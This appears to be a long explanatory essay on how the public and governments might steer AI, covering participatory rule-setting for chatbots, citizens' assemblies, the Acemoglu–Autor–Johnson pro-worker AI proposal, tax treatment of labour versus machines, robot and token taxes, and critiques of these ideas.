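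A consultation also gives people less power than a binding decision. The Democracy Levels framework, developed by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, ranks arrangements from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. OpenAI's 2025 study belongs near the consultation end, because the company chose the requests, interpreted the answers and could reject any proposal. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-authority rules. Anthropic trained the experimental model on rules its participants had approved, which gave them more power over that model but none over Claude. To make such a process binding, a developer would have to commit to the result beforehand or let an outside body judge its reasons for refusing.

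### What a chatbot says and what it is for

It would be partly unfair to say that both companies asked only how a product should speak and not what it should be for, because whether a chatbot will write propaganda aimed at individual voters is more than a matter of tone. Participants in the 2023 experiment could also propose their own statements, and one of the resulting rules favours the response that "most acts as humanity's helpers".

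But the form of the rules limited what they could achieve. An instruction that begins "Choose the response that" can only be used to compare two answers to the same request, so it cannot stop an employer from using the model to replace its phone staff. The researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because no rule of this kind would give the model a way to report anything. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out decisions about how a company is run, and worry that their method could distract from those decisions.

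A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026 was over such a decision. Abiri recounts that the department demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company's constitution covers its general-access models and not necessarily those it supplies to the military, so the limits were in a contract. The public would have had no say in those limits even if it had written the whole constitution.

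The Model Spec comes closer to addressing purpose because it commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. The public could debate that commitment and ask for evidence that the company keeps it. But the commitment concerns users, and a phone worker who loses her job to ChatGPT may never have used the product.

### Expertise, speed and minority rights

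One Project argues that citizens should set goals and limits for AI, and experts should work out how to meet them. This is its reply to the common objection that ordinary people know too little about AI to direct it. Kasy makes much the same argument about objectives. People still need information to choose goals well. OpenAI noted that participants in its study judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence on chatbots. Some participants might have answered differently if they had spent an hour reviewing evidence on both.

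Public decisions also take time. Well-known citizens' assemblies have taken months, during which a developer can release several models, though One Project says an assembly can produce policy in weeks. The delay is a serious problem for detailed rules about a new feature, but it matters less for questions that stay much the same from one model to the next, such as whether a city should replace its phone staff.

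Public control may be riskiest for minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method let either of the two groups detected by the software block a statement that the other liked, but it gave other groups no such protection. If disabled people made up 5 percent of each detected group and all rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily.

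The participants in 2023 favoured rules that help disabled people, but a different sample or a less sympathetic majority might not. Democracies protect minorities by giving people rights that an ordinary vote cannot remove and courts to enforce them. A public process for AI would need something similar. Company control carries the same risk, since managers can currently overrule a minority too.

### Citizens' assemblies

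A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to resemble the population. Members hear from experts and from advocates on each side, discuss the evidence, and make recommendations. This avoids some weaknesses of online surveys, which people usually answer alone and quickly.

Ireland has the best-known record with citizens' assemblies. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and voters approved it two years later with 62 percent in favour. An assembly of 99 citizens then spent five weekends on abortion and recommended much wider access. In 2018, 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Both bodies only gave advice. Parliament decided to hold the referendums, and voters made the final decision.

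The recommendations of France's climate convention were not binding, although One Project describes them that way. President Emmanuel Macron promised the convention's 150 members that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but they had no means of holding him to it. When they delivered 149 proposals in 2020, he immediately rejected three, and parliament later adopted weaker versions of many others.

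An assembly in British Columbia, Canada, had more authority. The government promised in advance to put the assembly's proposal for a new voting system to a referendum, and did so in 2005. Almost 58 percent of voters supported the change, just short of the 60 percent the government had required. Participatory budgets give residents more authority over a narrower subject by letting them decide how to spend public money. One Project reports that Porto Alegre in Brazil ran one for three decades, with up to $160 million in a single year.

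Some advocates want an assembly with power over AI companies. The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes one that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the leading AI companies and national governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she argues that such an assembly could slow the development of dangerously powerful systems. One Project proposes a similar body, with a technical staff to turn its goals into standards. It cites a poll in which 66 percent of Americans supported citizen panels that help set rules for AI.

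Such a body could choose its own questions, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's participants could not. Enforcing its answers would be harder. For that, One Project would rely on existing regulators, public shareholdings and control over the supply of advanced chips. Governments hold most of those powers, so even an assembly independent of them would need their agreement to make a company change anything.

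## The proposal for pro-worker AI: taxes, grants and public purchasing

Governments can also influence AI by changing which uses of it are profitable. The most detailed plan for this is *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They believe companies build too little technology of this kind.

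### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the idea with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, a job that 161,000 Americans held in 2024 at median pay of $79,000. The first, the Automator, uses cameras on a hard hat to give the wearer step-by-step instructions, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could service a plane. Airlines would stop paying for skills they no longer needed, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more mechanics.

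A trained mechanic sends the Assistant photographs, test data and notes. It recommends tests, fills in official forms and creates simulated repairs for practice. This helps mechanics handle rarer faults, but it also lets beginners do work that airlines used to reserve for veterans, so veterans may earn less. The last tool, Liftoff, retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, where they face little competition because few people do that work yet.

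Most real tools combine several of the five types of technological change that Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish:

| Type | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: a worker does the same task faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down |
| Capital-augmenting: a machine already in use improves | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down |
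| Automating: a machine takes over the task | A robot that installs cables | Down |
| Expertise-levelling: less-trained workers can do an expert's task | A finger clip that measures blood oxygen without a lab | Up for newcomers, often down for experts |
| Task-creating: people need new expertise | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Up |

Much of what people call augmentation does not clearly pass their test, because only the creation of new tasks does. Suppose an electrician wires 10 rooms a day at $50 each and earns $500. A better tool lets her wire 12, but every electrician buys one and competition cuts the price to $40. She now works faster but earns only $480, while customers gain from the lower price.

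Expertise is well paid only when employers need it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller trains for years. New kinds of work raise the value of expertise because few people are qualified to do them at first. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

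New work may still not go to the people who need it. After 1980, automation mainly removed factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was for professionals, technicians and managers. Not all new work requires scarce skills, either. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because people could learn the work quickly.

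The same technology can also be used to help workers or to monitor them. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners at a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest, explains how to remove a stain and uses a camera to check the result. Amazon's Flex app monitors delivery drivers and can end their work for the company. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little technically, and attribute the difference to the intention behind them. They say they do not know whether employers would profit more from using the cleaners' assistant as a monitoring tool. A subsidy for building such an assistant would therefore not be enough to keep it pro-worker, because the employer could later change its purpose.

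### Why the market might build too little

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why profit-seeking companies might not want tools like the Assistant, even if the tools make workers more productive. Managers in a dispute with a union may prefer machines that weaken it, even if those machines reduce output somewhat. Managers may also automate to avoid paying workers more than they could earn elsewhere, a premium that economists call a rent.

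Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour in a job that a machine could do for $25. In another job she would produce, and earn, only $20 an hour. The company saves $5 an hour by replacing her, but the economy spends $25 on the machine to free labour worth $20. Shareholders gain $5 and the worker loses $10. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies aim automation at jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

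Developers have their own reasons to focus on automation. They build what large customers ask for, and once they have staff and products for automating office work, the next automation product is easier to make and sell. Start-ups that hope those developers will buy them also build automation products. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the belief that the field's highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities, a belief that OpenAI's charter partly expresses.

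Acemoglu and colleagues have only thin evidence that these pressures have skewed the market. They concede that there is no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes to each use, and they rely on anecdotes. In the abstract of the working-paper version, they write only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment".

### Nine policies

| Policy | Whose incentives change | How |
|---|---|---|
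| Set goals for AI in health care and education | Developers that sell to hospitals and schools | Public bodies buy tools that support staff, and public insurers pay for care that uses them |
| Hire AI experts into government | Vendors and public agencies | Officials can write better contracts and check vendors' claims |
| Fund research on how people and AI work together | University and company researchers | Grants pay for work that developers neglect |
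| Hold prize competitions | Start-ups and research teams | The government rewards results and lets weak projects fail |
| Tax hiring and equipment equally | Employers | Replacing a worker no longer brings a tax saving |
| Enforce competition law | Dominant AI companies and start-ups | Start-ups depend less on selling to, or copying, the largest companies |
| Give workers a voice | Employers | Unions and safety rules limit untested or intrusive systems |
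| Protect expertise from copying | Developers and employers | Those who train AI on people's work may have to pay or ask |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Employers and less-credentialed workers | Nurses or paralegals may do more with AI, so tools for them find buyers |

The government has the most influence in sectors where it pays for services. The United States spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and government insurance programmes paid 43 percent of it. Public money also pays for 92 percent of primary and secondary education. Medicare could, for instance, pay for certain check-ups by nurses who use an AI tool, which would give clinics a reason to employ those nurses and developers a reason to design tools for them.

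Public purchasing can change hospital technology quickly, but a government with great buying power can also choose a poor objective. A 2009 law paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalised those that didn't, and the share using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. Doctors have complained ever since about the time they spend typing. Medicare's WISeR programme, also a form of public purchasing, pays companies a share of the spending they prevent.

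Grants have less money behind them. Federal spending on AI research was almost $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, a small fraction of what Anthropic alone expected to keep from its share sales. Industry hired close to 70 percent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. But $3 billion could pay for many tests of people and AI working together, which companies find expensive. For larger projects, Acemoglu and colleagues prefer prizes to contracts that specify a product in advance, though they doubt that a long list of publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States.

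### How US taxes treat workers and machines

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) adds up the taxes that affect an employer's choice between a person and a machine. For labour, it counts payroll tax, at 15.3 percent, and income tax, at roughly 10 percent for most earners. It also assumes that workers value a dollar of benefits, such as health insurance, at only about 65 cents. The resulting effective tax rate on labour is 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent after counting the public benefits that people lose when they take a job.

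Machines are taxed at much lower rates, mainly because of how quickly companies can deduct their cost. Suppose a company with a 21 percent tax rate buys a $100 machine and deducts the whole price at once. Its tax bill falls by $21, so it has spent $79 after tax. A year later the machine has earned $110 and is worn out. The company pays 21 percent of that in tax and keeps $86.90, which is 10 percent more than $79. It would have earned the same 10 percent with no tax, so the effective tax rate is zero. Borrowing to buy the machine can push the rate below zero, because the interest is deductible too.

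Brookings, in a summary of the 2020 research, identifies smaller immediate write-offs as a leading remedy. Congress did the opposite in 2025 and made full write-offs for equipment and software permanent. Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates the effect for corporations:

| Estimate | Labour | Equipment | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2000 | about 25.5% | about 20% | about 20% |
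| Same, 2010s | about 25.5% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Same, after the 2017 tax law | about 25.5% | about 5% | about 5% |
| Congressional Research Service, 2025, old law | no estimate | 10.8% | 13.3% custom, 20.2% off the shelf |
| Same, new law | no estimate | 3.3% | 1.8% |

The two sets of estimates use different methods, so the fall from 5 to 1.8 percent for software is not a precise measure of the change. Within the later set, though, the new law clearly cut the rates. It left the rate on training useful only inside one company at 1.8 percent, because companies could already deduct its cost immediately. Software therefore has a tax advantage over wages but not over this kind of training.

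An invented example shows how a gap between the tax rates on labour and capital can lead a company to waste resources. It adds a tax of 25 percent to the cost of labour and 5 percent to the cost of capital, the round rates Sara Brown gives in a summary for MIT's business school. The worker's cost to society is the value of whatever else she could do with her time.

| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
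| Cost to society | $80.00 | $90.00 |
| Tax | $20.00 | $4.50 |
| Company pays | $100.00 | $94.50 |

The company saves $5.50 by buying the machine, even though the machine uses $10 more in resources, because the government collects $15.50 less in tax. If the worker and the machine were both taxed at 15 percent, the worker would cost $92 and the machine $103.50, so the company would keep the worker. If the machine used only $70 in resources, it would cost the company $80.50, and the company would still replace her and should do so.

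The example simplifies how capital is taxed. The effective rate applies to the profit a machine earns after wear and tear, not to its whole cost, so it adds less than 5 percent to the price of using one. Most of the gap therefore comes from the tax on labour, and further tax cuts for machines have less effect than the falling rates suggest. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 write-offs lowered the cost of using business assets by 2.3 percent, enough to raise investment by about 1.4 percent.

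Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Compared with the rates of the 2010s, these would raise employment by 4 percent. Welfare would rise much less, by the equivalent of 0.38 percent more consumption, partly because the extra workers would give up free time they value.

The result depends on how people respond to taxes. The economists assume that savers would supply 0.65 percent more capital in the long run if they kept 1 percent more of the return, and that people would work 0.7 percent more if they kept 1 percent more of their wages. Some economic theory assumes a far stronger response from savers, which would make taxing capital much more costly to the economy. The economists still find that the tax system favoured capital if savers would supply 1 percent more instead of 0.65 percent, but a new calculation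 would need current tax rates on labour as well as machines.

### The case for and against a robot tax

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, has suggested that a robot that takes a person's job should be taxed as the person was. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo propose a more precise version: an extra tax on machines only in tasks where people still have an advantage. If other taxes stayed as they were in the 2010s, the best rate would be 10.15 percent, and companies would automate a task only when doing so cut its cost by more than that. In the example, after the 5 percent tax on machines, the $90 machine saves 5.5 percent, so the worker stays, but the $70 machine saves 26.5 percent and still replaces her.

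The economists estimate that such a tax would raise employment by 1.14 percent and reduce output by 0.1 percent. The loss of output is small because the tax stops companies from replacing workers only where doing so barely saves money. But in their basic model the tax is a second-best policy, because companies would make the right choice without it if governments taxed labour and capital at the right rates. A reason to discourage automation remains even at those rates only when the economists let taxes influence which machines people invent.

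Collecting the tax would be hard. An official would have to decide what a person could have done almost as cheaply, and would find no replaced workers at a new company that had never hired anyone. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment, objects that the economists ignore what people do after a machine frees them from a task, as when shop staff no longer have to work at the checkout. ITIF (2020), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, warned that taxing machinery more would slow wage growth.

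Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo themselves cite some evidence that supports these critics. Employment rose 2 percent in counties where companies benefited more from faster write-offs, relative to counties where they benefited less, with no change in wages. Much new equipment evidently needs people to run it. A general tax on machinery would apply to that equipment too, so the economists distinguish such a tax from a tax on automation.

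Politicians in 2026 have mostly proposed other taxes. Most of the options in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) would tax data centres, chips, data or AI companies, not employers that automate.

One option is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In August, Representative Casar and two fellow Democrats announced a token tax bill (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The tax would pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants AI companies to contribute to a public investment fund that could pay dividends to citizens, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The companies would pay in shares, giving the fund up to half of each company, according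 to 方's *抗衡AI取代人力 美國政界學界倡議徵稅方案* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary. It also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants data centres to pay more for the water and power they use, and that President Donald Trump opposes restrictions on AI.

| Tax | Who pays | Effect on the choice between replacing and assisting a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Employers that replace people | Favours assisting, if officials can identify replacement |
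| Equal taxes on labour and machines | Employers | Removes the tax advantage of replacing |
| Token tax | AI companies and business users | Little, unless AI alone uses more tokens |
| Data-centre charges | Data-centre operators | Little |
| Payment in shares | Large AI companies | None directly, but the public gets part of the profit |

In the customer-service example, AI alone cost $2.70 less per contact than a person with AI. If both used the same number of tokens, a token tax would not change that gap. It would only make a person without AI cheaper by comparison. The tax may be a reasonable way to raise money for people who lose their jobs, but it would do little to steer companies towards tools like the Assistant.

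### Whether "pro-worker" is a clear category

The economist Joshua Gans finds a contradiction in the definition. A pro-worker tool should expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that spreads a skill makes it less scarce. Gans points out that universal education did the same by removing the premium that the few people who could read once earned, yet nobody calls it bad for workers.

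Suppose ten scribes earn $100 a day and 90 labourers earn $20, for a total of $2,800. After everyone learns to read, all 100 earn $40, for a total of $4,000. The scribes' expertise has lost more than half its value, but workers as a group earn much more. Acemoglu and colleagues would call this levelling and say its effect is mixed. That is accurate about the scribes, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a government should pay for schools.

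They partly answer this by writing that technologies outside the category may still be socially desirable. Their proposal to loosen licensing would also expose doctors and lawyers to this kind of competition. A government could instead ask who gains, who loses and how much each counts, as in Kasy's welfare formula, without using the label. It would then support many levelling tools, and might use some of the gains to compensate people like the scribes.

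Gans also asks what the market has failed to price. For pollution the answer is clear, because a factory does not pay for the damage it causes. He sees no equally clear answer for AI, and calls the nine policies a "laundry list". This is a fair criticism of hiring experts or encouraging competition, which would be sensible whatever happened to AI. It is weaker against the argument about rents and against the tax proposal, which addresses a gap between two tax rates that distorts a specific decision.

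### A cost to democracy that companies do not pay

Bonomi (2026), in *The Division of Understanding*, suggests something else the market may leave out. In Bonomi's economic model, people learn from their jobs and use that knowledge when they vote. At a port, an inspector knows customs rules and a crane operator knows how to unload ships, while a coordinator has to understand how the port's operations fit together. Coordinators are therefore better, on average, at judging a complicated proposal such as a port expansion. Politicians make more effort when more voters can tell a good policy from a bad one.

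A company puts its AI wherever each unit of computing capacity saves the most labour. Bonomi writes this saving as ρ = ℓ/a, where ℓ is the human labour a unit of work requires and a is the computing capacity AI needs to do it. Suppose 20 coordinators and 80 specialists run a port, and the available AI could do the work of either 10.2 coordinators or 10 specialists. The company automates coordination because that saves slightly more labour.

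That leaves 9.8 coordinators and 80 specialists, so coordinators fall from 20 percent of the workforce to about 11 percent. Automating specialist work would have raised their share to about 22 percent. If displaced workers find jobs in the same proportions, output is only 0.2 percent higher under the company's choice, but far fewer voters have work that teaches them how a whole system operates.

Bonomi proves that the company's choice is worse for society when AI's advantage in coordination is small enough and the policies at stake benefit everyone alike. As that advantage shrinks towards zero, the extra output disappears while the loss of understanding remains. If AI were much better at coordination, the extra output could outweigh the loss. No company takes the loss into account, because its staff are too few to change an election.

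The model describes a possible market failure but does not measure it. Bonomi's survey evidence from the Netherlands and the euro area shows a link between people's jobs and what they know about policy, but not that the jobs caused the knowledge. His result also complicates the aim of protecting jobs, since in this case society does better when AI takes over narrow work.

### Whether officials can predict the effects

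*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that governments cannot know in advance which technologies will help workers. People expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis, and GPS helped to create ride-hailing and delivery apps. Officials who favoured existing jobs might have prevented the creation of jobs they couldn't foresee.

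The history supports caution about choosing products. But the effects in each example took time to appear, and bank teller jobs in the United States eventually declined as customers moved to online banking. A government that had done nothing because the number of branches was growing would have misjudged what later happened to tellers.

Acemoglu and colleagues agree that prediction is hard, and they are themselves uncertain about the cleaners' assistant. Their better reply is that governments already influence the direction of technology through taxes, research budgets and health insurance. Taxing a worker and a machine equally requires no forecast about either. Prizes for results require less foresight than a contract for a particular product. Choosing which hospital tools deserve public money requires more foresight, so AEI's objection is strongest there. AEI itself supports training, competition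 and a stronger safety net.

### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford made a related case for steering AI in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. In 1950 the computer scientist Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, and Brynjolfsson argues that researchers have since focused too much on imitating people. Workers lose bargaining power when machines can do what they do. He calls this a trap because, if it happens to most people, they also lose the political influence they would need to demand a share of the gains.

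Imitation also limits what people can gain. Brynjolfsson imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automates every job of the time. Pots and tunics would become almost free, but nobody would have vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing new things. Yet he argues that engineers, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate, partly because of taxes.

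Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's task can augment another person's job. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which let many more people earn money by driving. They expect AI to do the same in other fields, for example by letting nurses do work that once required a doctor's diagnosis. They add that earlier computers often augmented people who were already well paid, and so widened inequality. In their view, policymakers should look at whose tasks a machine takes over, and judge the results instead of the engineers' aim.

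The American taxi trade provides evidence for both sides. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of drivers rose sharply between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the average for all workers. Established drivers were worse off, but many newcomers chose the work over their other options. The newcomers benefited only because a car still needed a driver. Driverless taxis, which now operate in several American cities, automate the driving that navigation software had opened to more people.

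In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans also disputes the claim that much automation displaces people for little gain. He argues that reorganising a business around AI is so difficult that companies do it only when the benefit is large, and he cites programmers whose productivity rose by up to half with an AI assistant. Klarna's reversal on customer service shows that companies can misjudge the benefit, but also that they can correct the mistake.

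### When AI can work alone

The objection that has gained the most ground since the proposal appeared is that AI can now do expert work without the person it is supposed to help. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI was not ready to automate most expert work. They argued that an automatic system has to be almost flawless, while an assistant can be useful even if it often errs, because an expert can catch its mistakes. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in most of GDPval's comparisons on office tasks.

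Requiring AI to be flawless was too strict a test, because experts make mistakes too. An employer will compare the machine's errors and cost with the person's. If AI can learn new work as quickly as people can, creating new tasks will no longer guarantee people jobs, which removes the main reason for treating technology that creates new tasks as safe.

The results are less decisive for work outside an office. In mid-2026 the best AI agent still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which required only a computer. Electricians, nurses and aircraft mechanics also have to work with their hands. One existing tool that Acemoglu and colleagues describe helps Schneider Electric's engineers diagnose faults in electrical equipment and reportedly halved the time they spent on maintenance reports, but someone still has to go to the factory and repair the machine.

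Acemoglu and colleagues also reply that people could use the prospect of AGI to argue against any long-term investment except AGI itself. They think AGI is distant, but their case for governments to prepare for several possible futures does not depend on that forecast. A tool that repays its cost in two years is worth buying even if a machine replaces its user in five. Retraining a mechanic for a 20-year career in spacecraft repair is much riskier, although Liftoff is the tool that best fits their definition of pro-worker AI.

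Equalising the taxes on people and machines can save jobs only where the two cost nearly the same. If machines become far cheaper, companies will replace people at any plausible tax rate, and governments will lose revenue from taxes on wages just as more people need support. According to 方, the economist Anton Korinek suggests taxing consumption instead, including AI services. Tracy Gordon and Elena Spatoulas of the Tax Policy Center would tax income from capital more effectively, because they expect most of the gains from AI to go to capital.
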